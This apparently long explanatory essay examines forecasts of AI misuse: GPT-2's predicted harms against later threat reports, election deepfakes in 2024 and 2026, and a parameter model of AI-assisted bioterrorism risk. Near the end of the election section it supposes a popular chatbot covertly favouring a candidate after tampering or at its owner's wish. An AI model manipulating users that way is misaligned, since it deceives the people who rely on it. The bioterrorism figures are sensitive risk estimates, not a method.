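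Clark also regretted that OpenAI hadn't done more experiments. He wrote that the study comparing synthetic news with real news had helped ground the discussion, but that OpenAI had no similar evidence for its prediction about impersonation. He suspected that the secrecy had backfired by making other researchers keen to build and release models like GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong.

In his essay he was judging his own work, and he didn't go through the four uses one by one or say what would count as each of them happening. "Everything we listed here happened" is therefore an easy standard to meet, because a single fake news article would satisfy it. His conclusions about timing and severity are more persuasive because they count against his own team. He drew from them the general lesson that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee what others will do with it, yet have a poor record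 of predicting when, on what scale and with how much harm.

### The four uses in recent threat reports

Since February 2024 OpenAI has published reports on people it has caught misusing its models. The October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* puts the total so far at more than 40 networks, or about two a month. These reports are evidence of observed use, but they have no denominator, and OpenAI chooses which cases to describe. It also can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers. The reports' dates therefore show when a use was established enough for OpenAI to catch organised groups at it, which may be well after the use began.

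The use of AI for **spam and phishing** had been documented by 2025. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered cases of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and a scam in which victims pay to unlock earnings that don't exist. That October, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that groups with alleged links to China had used the company's models to write phishing messages aimed at Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities.

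**Faked and abusive posts** were also well established by then. The June 2025 cases included comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who posed as Americans and posted AI-written comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also tried to get the model to write insults against a Chinese dissident, but it refused.

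**Impersonation**, the use for which OpenAI had no experiment in 2019, was among the best documented by early 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They posed as real lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and had ChatGPT make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

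**Misleading news articles** are harder to date. A network linked to Rybar, a Russian group, used ChatGPT to translate and write material for its social media accounts. One of the Chinese operations in the June 2026 report produced articles as well as comments. But most of the political material in these cases was short comments and cartoons. Organised groups were producing slanted articles with AI by early 2026, and probably earlier, but the evidence that such articles had become common is weaker than for the other three uses.

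The earliest of these 2025 cases came about six years after OpenAI's announcement. Clark wrote in June 2024 that people were already using AI for the purposes on the list, which would make the delay closer to five years. None of these sources shows the year when a use went from occasional to common.

The reports are also relevant to his view that the harm was smaller than expected. Most of the posts in the June 2026 cases got little or no engagement. In February, OpenAI found that posts from the same AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on the account's popularity. Zhang's optimism about deceptive technologies looks reasonable so far for political propaganda, at least for the campaigns that OpenAI caught.

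The record looks worse for fraud. One romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and its operators' messages suggested they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify the figures. The group that impersonated lawyers most often used ChatGPT to translate its conversations with victims, and OpenAI had listed translation among the beneficial uses in 2019.

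### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI said only that it could imagine the four uses, and a statement like that can't turn out to be false. Even the bolder claim that people *will* use language models for phishing could not have been scored in 2019, because without a deadline the event could always still happen later. With the deadline "by the end of 2020", the claim could have been scored on 1 January 2021.

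A date alone isn't enough, because someone may well have sent a phishing email written by GPT-2 within a week of its release. The prediction also needs resolution criteria, a written rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the event has happened. For phishing, OpenAI could have written:

*If the full GPT-2 model is public by the end of 2019, then by the end of 2020 an email provider or a government agency will publish evidence that one group sent at least 10,000 phishing messages written by a language model.*

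The opening condition allows for the possibility that withholding the model might itself prevent the misuse. On Clark's account, most predictions of this kind with a 2020 deadline would have failed. OpenAI would then have discovered its poor sense of timing three years before Clark wrote his essay, while it was making decisions about more capable models.

How much it should have learned depends on the probabilities. Suppose it had given each of the four uses an 80% chance of appearing by the end of 2020, and none had appeared. If the four were independent, the chance of that would be 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about 1 in 600, and the forecasts would look badly overconfident. But all four depended on how good language models became and how easy they were to use, so a single misjudgement about either could have made all four forecasts wrong. Four failures would still have been a sign of overconfidence,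 but a weaker one than the 1 in 600 figure suggests.

A forecaster who gives probabilities for several deadlines can later see whether they were wrong about the event or only about its date. Someone in 2019 might have given large-scale phishing with language models a 10% chance by the end of 2020, 40% by the end of 2022 and 90% by the end of 2026. Someone else might have given 90% for all three dates. They would agree about the long run but disagree about whether there was an emergency, and that disagreement is easy to miss when both say that it "will happen".

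That disagreement mattered to OpenAI's decision. Holding a model back for nine months helps most if people would otherwise misuse it in that time, or if others use the time to prepare. It does little about misuse five years away. Clark estimated that a model which cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 would cost about $500 in 2024, so no developer could have kept GPT-2's abilities out of reach for that long. He still supported one 2019 proposal without reservation, which was for governments to track what AI systems can do and how people use them. That would have been worth starting whether the misuse was one year away or six.

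## Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Unlike OpenAI's list of misuses for GPT-2, the next widespread alarm about AI and deception was tied to specific dates, because it was about elections. More than 60 countries, with over half the world's population between them, voted in 2024. By then almost anyone could make a deepfake, a realistic but false image, recording or video produced with AI, and many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the voting.

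### What people forecast

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, issued a much-quoted warning in *Global Risks 2024* (2024). The report named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. A companion article (World Economic Forum, 2024) predicted "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" over the same period.

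According to IISD, a research institute, the Forum asked 1,490 experts how severe each risk would be, so the result is not a forecast of what will happen by a deadline. An asteroid strike, for example, would be extremely severe but is extremely unlikely. The Forum also announced that 30% of its experts expected an elevated chance of global catastrophes within two years. That is the share of experts who held this opinion, not the probability of a catastrophe, and it doesn't show how high they thought that chance was.

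The Forum's report did contain one judgement about likelihood. AI-generated misinformation ranked second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, as Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler noted in an analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024). But the ranking doesn't show how likely such a crisis was, since a risk in second place could have a 50% or a 5% chance of causing one.

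Officials used stronger language but gave no numbers. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". Polls mostly measured worry. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, cites one in which most Americans worried that people would use AI to create and spread false information about the presidential candidates. A single fake picture posted online would make that worry come true, so it was practically certain to happen.

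Some researchers had predicted the opposite. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall arguing that AI would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, because it makes falsehoods easier to produce but no easier to distribute. They didn't give a probability either, but they named a mechanism that other people could check. People can argue about whether what followed was bad enough to count, but they can't score any of these forecasts.

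### What happened

In October 2024, Carr and Köhler found that deepfakes had been rarer and less effective than most people expected. In the best-known American case, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to a review by the fact-checker PolitiFact, published by Poynter (2024). The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact thought the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

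Two European elections are harder to dismiss. In late 2023, days before Slovakia's election, a fake recording appeared to catch the leader of Progressive Slovakia discussing how to rig the vote. His party unexpectedly lost, and nobody knows whether the recording made a difference. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a covert campaign on TikTok. The suspicions were more about coordinated accounts and hidden promotion than fake videos. A forecast that online manipulation would disrupt a national election in 2024 would have come true, but as far as anyone can show, no deepfake decided one.

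In the most detailed check, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections to see whether the people responsible had meant to deceive anyone. They judged that in 39 cases there was no intent to deceive. Some people made parodies, and some candidates openly used AI to translate their speeches. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters.

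The other 39 cases were deceptive, but four of those were scams that used fake videos of politicians to take people's money. Without the scams, 35 of 74 cases (47%) were deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan originally wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, but later corrected this to half.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they then estimated what it would have cost to hire a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make similar content without AI. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to have been made with a hired actor and no AI.

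The two researchers made these judgements themselves, after publicly predicting that AI would matter little. They also acknowledged that 78 was a surprisingly small number for the whole world and that the database might have many gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023. Any such list also leaves out fakes good enough to go unnoticed.

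The study's cost estimates are for single fakes. At $300 each, a thousand different fakes would cost $300,000 without AI, compared with $1,000 at the Biden recording's price of $1 each. The study gives good evidence that people didn't need AI to make the fakes that journalists found, but it can't rule out that AI would matter to someone who wanted to make a thousand.

American intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion about foreign governments. In September 2024, the Foreign Malign Influence Center judged that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. Russia's propagandists often preferred actors to AI. In one staged video, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. Citing anonymous sources, Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that a classified 2025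 assessment of Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns found no evidence that any of them had successfully interfered. This does not show that the campaigns failed, since small changes in opinion are very hard to detect.

### From a fake to a changed vote

A deepfake can change an election only if someone wants to make it and prefers it to a simpler fake, it reaches voters, and enough of them believe it and vote differently. Most warnings about deepfakes in the 2024 elections concerned what Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility in their framework, and left out most of these steps.

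Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the American candidates, though many of those users probably wanted to make a joke. Professional campaigners were more cautious because they feared for their reputations.

Predictions about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were most visibly wrong about which tools people would use to deceive voters. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the American election, found "cheap fakes", deceptions made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content. One example of a cheap fake is a recording slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi predicting that his opponent would not win. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to 1. Meta reported that AI content made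 up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections in 2024.

Reaching an audience was also difficult, and AI did little to help. Many people saw Donald Trump's posts suggesting that Taylor Swift's fans supported him, but he already had millions of followers, and some of the pictures were real photographs. A study co-written by Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes.

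Deepfakes often served their purpose even when viewers didn't believe them. In a database of political deepfakes built by researchers at Purdue University, satire was the most common purpose. After Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, AI pictures of pets in danger spread widely online, but they illustrated the claim and did not start it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, which is also why crude fakes work so well.

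A fake can change few votes if most of the people it reaches already support the side it favours. In an invented example, a fake reaches 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 already support that side. If 10% of the other 20,000 believe it, and 5% of those believers switch sides, the fake moves 100 votes. With the same percentages, a fake that reached 10 million voters would move 10,000 votes, which has been enough to decide some very close elections. The example ignores supporters who become more likely to turn out.

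Carr and Köhler compared election results with earlier polls and found no clear sign that AI had swung any of the elections. But final polls are often wrong by two or three percentage points, so this comparison could have revealed only a large effect. The evidence that few people used deepfakes to deceive is much better than the evidence about how voters responded.

### Earlier scares as a base rate

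A forecaster in January 2024 could have asked how often new ways of faking things had disrupted earlier elections. Kapoor and Narayanan give a short history of fears about such methods. In 1912, worry about photo retouching led an American politician to introduce a bill that would have made it a crime to edit someone's picture without consent, but the Senate did not pass it. People worried about GPT-2 in 2019, about deepfakes before the 2020 American election, about Meta's LLaMA language model in 2023, and about photo-editing tools on phones in 2024. None of these fears came true on the scale people expected.

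Five scares that passed without a disaster justify starting with a low probability, but not a tiny one. If each had carried a 20% chance of serious disruption, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that none of them caused it (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The five are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because some of them overlap and because the researchers chose them to illustrate fears that had not come true.

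The answer also depends on the reference class. All five concern new ways to *make* false content, while a list of new ways to *spread* it would include social media. In KJZZ's *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026), the interviewer recalls that intelligence agencies and a Senate committee found that Russia had interfered in 2016 by confusing the public debate, without tampering with the votes. If distribution is the main constraint, the second list is a better guide to what could go wrong, and its record is worse.

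*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues more generally that AI's abilities can improve quickly, while its effects on society arrive only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. On this view, a forecaster who sees an impressive demonstration should expect a long delay before the technology has much effect, and the 2024 elections fit that expectation.

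### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

The warnings may also have been right and led people to take precautions that worked. When that happens, a forecast of disaster looks afterwards like a false alarm. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2019 when it tried to learn from the absence of GPT-2 misuse.

Governments and technology companies took precautions in 2024. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, and days after the Biden call the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its products, and its image generator rejected requests to depict real people. Technology companies signed an accord against deceptive election content at the Munich conference. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, believes this attention made a difference. Frazier gives much of the credit to the AI companies and wants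 governments to turn their voluntary measures into law. But his account relies largely on reports by Anthropic and OpenAI about how well their own safeguards worked.

The safeguards had gaps, which helps to separate the two explanations. PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to make pictures that would have supported the story about Haitians and pets. People could also run image generators on their own computers, where no company could refuse a request. If other tools had refused many people who were determined to deceive, some would have switched to these, and fact-checkers should have found more deepfakes. They found few from any source, which suggests that demand was low. But fear of prosecution would reduce deepfakes from every tool, so this evidence does less to rule out the law as an explanation.

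Better evidence would come from tracking what people did after the companies refused their requests. Some presumably gave up, and others may have tried different wording or made fakes without AI. If most of them made fakes without AI, the safeguards reduced the number of deepfakes without reducing deception. Only the companies have the records to find out. Researchers could also compare similar election races in states with and without deepfake laws, before and after the laws took effect. However, online videos cross state borders, and the states that pass laws may be those that expect the most trouble.

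Forecasters can make this easier by giving two probabilities in advance. Someone in January 2024 might have put the chance of a serious incident at 15% if governments and companies did nothing more, and 5% if they tightened their rules. That would have shown how much of the forecaster's optimism depended on the rules, and stopped them from crediting prevention whenever nothing happened.

### The 2026 midterms

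Isolated incidents continued in 2025. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win easily.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a bigger test. Warnings returned, including The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), published a month before the vote. This time campaigns did use the technology. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reported that spending on these ads had grown more than 3,000-fold since the 2024 cycle.

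The figure comes from researchers at Wesleyan University who track political advertising. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), they looked for ads with an AI label, followed news reports and checked suspicious pictures themselves. They had found 33 ads by May, 164 by early September and close to 300 by the last weekend before the vote. They are sure that they missed some, and they may have missed more in 2024, when AI was less newsworthy. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts spending on all advertising in the cycle at more than $7 billion, so on these figures AI ads received under 3% of the money.

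Even so, 2024 was a very bad guide to how much campaigns would use AI. Slow adoption is a poor default assumption for advertising, because a team can start using a video generator without reorganising anything. The potential savings had also grown. Kapoor and Narayanan found that AI saved a few hundred dollars at most on a crude fake. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, told the New York Times that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. That is one man's estimate, but it would explain why professionals started using AI for expensive scenes before propagandists had much use for it in cheap ones.

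Most of the money for ads made with AI in 2026 came from American candidates, parties and political groups, whereas many forecasters in 2024 had pictured anonymous fakes from abroad. Much of what these groups made was openly absurd, such as an ad that put Democratic politicians inside a Trojan horse. Other ads were closer to what people had feared. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. By mid-October, only 27% of the ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found carried a label disclosing the use of AI.

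Both men won. More than 90% of the spending had supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggests that the ads may have failed to sway voters partly because they were often absurd. But the losses don't show that the ads had no effect, because many polls had predicted the Democrats' landslide, and a candidate who lost by six points might have lost by eight without the ads. Ken Paxton, who lost to Talarico, had won his party's primary after an ad supporting him showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat, but that doesn't prove that AI ads work either. To measure their effect, a campaign would have to show them in randomly chosen areas and not in others. A New York University study suggests that such ads are more likely to mobilise supporters or raise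 money than to change anyone's choice of candidate, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026).

Foreign campaigns again struggled to find an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes three networks of China-linked accounts that got most of their attention from one another. A Russian operation produced more than 150,000 posts on X, aimed at Israeli and French voters as well as Americans. Iran's operatives got around this problem by using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placing almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Most of the stories were about relations between Iran and the United States, not the midterms.

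The midterms are also a rough test of whether precautions prevented harm in 2024, because some of those precautions have since weakened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* describes how the Trump administration cut back its work against foreign disinformation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports weaker cooperation between federal officials, the states and industry. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that most popular chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it.

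Suppose someone had thought the two explanations, precautions and low demand, equally likely. They might have expected a 50% chance of serious disruption in 2026 if precautions were what had prevented it before, and 10% if demand was low. The election passed without serious disruption, which had a 50% chance under the first explanation and a 90% chance under the second. Their probability for the precautions explanation should then fall from 50% to

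0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36.

Even that shift may be too large. More states had deepfake laws than in 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had set up dedicated election teams, so someone who believed precautions work could have put the chance of disruption below 50%. Attackers may also have been less interested. Chris Krebs, who once led the federal agency that protects election systems, told KJZZ that Russia's resources were stretched across several countries. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, thought it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked, according to CNA.

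### What 2024 can still predict

The experience of 2024 still helps answer one narrow question about 2028, whether an anonymous fake clip will decide a national election. Limited reach and partisan loyalty were still obstacles in 2026, when the technology was much better. A low probability seems right, with some allowance for a very close race and a fake released too late to correct.

Election results don't show the slower effects of deepfakes, such as a loss of trust in real evidence. Politicians were already taking advantage of that doubt in 2024. Trump, for example, falsely claimed that a picture of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. Ahmed, the Singapore researcher, considers the gradual loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. Surveys could track that trust over several years, but a forecaster would first have to choose a measure and say how large a fall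 would count.

The 2024 elections also provide little evidence about persuasion through conversation, since nearly all the famous cases were pictures, recordings and videos. Carr and Köhler suggested at the time that chatbots which build relationships with their users might later be more effective, because people are more easily persuaded by someone they trust. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire answer because it costs the person money.

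These results concern the last steps in the chain, where people believe a message and act on it. They make it harder to argue that AI isn't persuasive enough to matter. But researchers recruit their participants, whereas a campaign has to get voters' attention, and most voters have no reason to talk to a stranger's political chatbot.

Many people, however, already talk to a chatbot every day. If one of those chatbots began to favour a candidate, because its owner wanted it to or someone had tampered with it, it would already have an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution, which held up well in 2024 and fairly well in 2026, would then give no reassurance. None of their 78 cases was of this kind, so forecasters would need to estimate the probability of one from other evidence, starting with how often the owners of newspapers and television channels have used them to help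 a candidate.

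## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism from past attacks

Some experts fear that AI systems will teach more people to make dangerous viruses, and others find this speculative. Biological attacks are so rare that people can disagree about their probability for decades without learning who was right. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so any base rate has to be estimated from other events.

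In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), the American senator Richard Lugar reported an early attempt to put numbers on such attacks. He sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, summarises the result as a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. But none of the questions asked for that figure. The experts gave a separate probability for each kind of attack, and these were the median answers:

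| Event | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% | 20% |
| A "major" biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 20% |
| A "major" chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 15% |
| A dirty bomb (one that scatters radioactive material) affecting "a major portion of a city" | 25% | 40% |

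The 50% was Lugar's own inference. He wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70% over ten. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the five-year medians would give

1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.48.

He pointed out that the risks aren't independent, so adding them isn't strictly valid. Someone who accepted all four medians could put the chance of at least one attack anywhere between 25% and 60%. It would be 25% if the other attacks only happened alongside a dirty bomb, and 60% if no two kinds happened in the same five years.

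People also misreported the combined figure when they repeated it. The research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2024) catalogued publications citing the survey, including a Bellona Foundation news post whose link describes a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act" in the next decade. The 70% was for any of the four kinds of attack, and the median for a nuclear explosion was 20%.

### What happened by 2010

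Between 2005 and 2010, there was no nuclear attack, no dirty bomb that contaminated a large part of a city, and no major biological attack. Tin and colleagues (2022), whom Righetti cites, counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them caused by the anthrax letters of 2001.

The chemical question is harder to settle because it had no resolution criteria. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs that carried chlorine. The gas injured hundreds of people, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. A forecaster could argue either way about whether these were major chemical attacks that inflicted numerous fatalities.

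A looser definition would have made the forecast look far too low. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. If the question had been whether any terrorist would *obtain* such a weapon within five years, the answer would almost certainly have been yes.

Even on the strictest reading, five years without any of the four kinds of attack is weak evidence against the experts. Their median estimates, treated as independent, implied a 52% chance that none would happen. But the outcome is strong evidence against the most confident answers. Four experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%, and four put the chance of a major biological attack at 97% or more. Neither attack had happened by 2015. Lugar published the experts' names but not which answers each had given.

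He also warned that this wasn't a scientific poll. He had chosen experts whose opinions he valued, and none of them thought their country was spending too much on stopping the spread of these weapons. They may have been right about the spending, but people who work on a danger every day can picture it more easily than most.

### A model with six parameters

Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, asked about a much narrower event. In his report, one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, releases a virus they have made. The attack counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. This threshold is far clearer than "numerous fatalities", but his estimates leave out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people.

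AI companies already test whether their systems can help with biological work. Such a test measures capability, and he wanted to convert the result into a probability of harm. His model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

He estimated the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (here "science graduates"), and everyone else. These are his central estimates without further help from AI:

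| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid arrest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
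| E: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The report's summary tables label O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who would *not* be. A value of 26% therefore means that about three-quarters would fail at this stage.

### Where the numbers come from

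The number of people is the easiest to estimate, because the estimate doesn't rely on past attacks. American universities award about 435,000 science degrees a year. Righetti multiplied this by 25 to cover 25 years of graduates, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives about 23 million, which he rounded to 20 million.

There is much less evidence on laboratory success. He found no published experiment on how well novices do at this work, so he relied mainly on judgement. A panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. In a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), the answers implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs.

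As a check, he borrowed error rates from other skilled work. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps, and an expert fails at each as often as surgeons make serious errors, about 3% of the time, the chance of getting through all 14 is 0.97¹⁴ = 0.65. With other borrowed error rates, an expert's chance ranged from 9% to 97%. His reference classes for how quickly people give up on a hard task included dieters and people with New Year's resolutions. He estimated that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles.

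For the share who would get past practical obstacles, the answer depends heavily on the reference class:

- Of all 581 recorded attempts to obtain one of these weapons, 45% succeeded.
- Of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent, 10 succeeded, or 21%.
- Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured the president, or 6%.
- Of 23 elaborate, high-value robberies, 18 succeeded, or 78%.

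The robberies, like the imagined attack, need patience and careful planning, but the robbers usually have more resources than a lone terrorist. Presidents have far better protection than most targets. The estimate therefore uses these two classes as limits and gives more weight to the weapons cases. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but its 21% success rate is imprecise because it is based on only 48 cases. The rate may also be too high, since attempts that fail early are less likely to be recorded in a database.

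His estimate that one attack in five would become an epidemic rests largely on private conversations with experts. He multiplied three rough judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result was 16%, which he rounded up to 20%. Experts in his survey tended to give either high or low probabilities that such a virus exists, so the 20% estimate is a compromise that few of them may hold.

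Deaths are easier to estimate because natural epidemics provide a long record. One of his sources, Marani and colleagues (2021), covers epidemics since 1600. Most are small and a few are enormous, so the average death toll depends mainly on how much weight the largest ones get.

### Estimating intent without a precedent

The share of people who would try is the hardest parameter to estimate, and the one for which past attacks matter most. Righetti counted someone as trying if they put in at least a month of serious effort. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree, which gives 6 or 7 cases among roughly 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or about 0.01 per million graduates per year.

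None of those people was trying to start an epidemic, so a colleague reviewed past cases and judged whether each group would have pursued an epidemic weapon if it could have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked like a strong case, and six others were possible. This is a sensible way to use old cases for a new event, but it relies on imagining what people would have done in other circumstances, which is very easy to do for a vivid group such as a doomsday cult.

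He also compared epidemic terrorism with pilots deliberately crashing airliners, mass shootings and serial murder, and thought it at least ten times rarer than any of them. His other main comparison was with plots to assassinate American presidents. In an appendix, he spreads the 32 plots over about 175 million adults and the decades since the war, and gets one plot a year per 400 million people, or 0.0025 per million. The main chapter instead gives 32 plots per 400 million, or about 0.1 per million, which is 32 times too high and appears to be a slip.

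The error could have raised his final figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million, which is midway in ratio terms between 0.01 and 0.1. With 0.0025 in place of 0.1, the midpoint would be 0.005, one-sixth as high. He doesn't say that he used the midpoint, and he had other reasons for a higher figure, mainly that many plots never become public. For example, the United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year there probably intend to use it.

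The absence of any epidemic attack in fifty years is evidence against a high annual risk, but it barely helps distinguish between lower ones. If the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been only an 8% chance of fifty years without an attack, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But that chance is 61% at a risk of 1% a year and 93% at 0.15%. The record is weaker still because synthetic biology emerged only in the last twenty years or so, and the earlier years show little about what people would do with it.

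### One line of the calculation

A reader who multiplies the table's figures for science graduates gets 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million, or a 0.16% chance of an attack each year. Righetti reports 0.1%. The difference comes from the 1%. His range for laboratory success runs from 0.1% to 4%, and the midpoint in ratio terms (the square root of the two limits multiplied together) is 0.63%. The other three figures in the line are already midpoints of this kind. With 0.63%, the calculation is:

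20,000,000 × 0.0063 × 0.26 ≈ 33,000 people who could do it

33,000 × 0.03 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so science graduates would cause one about every 5,000 years.

His figures for the other groups are 0.35% for biology PhDs and 0.05% for everyone else. Fewer than one in a thousand people in the model are PhDs, but they account for about 70% of the attacks because he thinks they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try and far more likely to succeed.

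The three figures add up to 0.5%, yet he gives the chance of an attack from any group as 1%. He got his totals from a simulation that picks a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. A few very high draws pull up the total, so its median can be well above the sum of the groups' medians. The tables also seem to mix means with medians. The interactive version of the model that accompanies the report is better than the rounded tables for testing different assumptions.

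### What two AI thresholds would change

Righetti then supposed that a future AI system had crossed two capability thresholds. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus in the laboratory by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. It also helps them to write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He assumed that nobody had added safeguards in response. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. These are the annual probabilities of an epidemic, with 90% ranges:

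| | Righetti's estimate | Reviewers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Both thresholds crossed | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

If the higher risk lasted for a decade, his central estimate would imply about a 10% chance of at least one epidemic, compared with 1.5% at the baseline. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are averages over possible futures, and in most years nobody would die.

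The reviewers' agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards his. He acknowledged this risk of anchoring. Their answers also varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

The sevenfold increase reflects a change in intent as well as capability. He doubled the share of science graduates and others who would try, reasoning that more people might attempt an attack if they thought it would work. With the rounded figures, leaving intent at its old level would reduce the new risk estimate by about 40%. He left the share who get past practical obstacles unchanged. Better planning advice would help people at that stage, but he assumed that those who reached it would be less able on average than before, which would cancel out the benefit.

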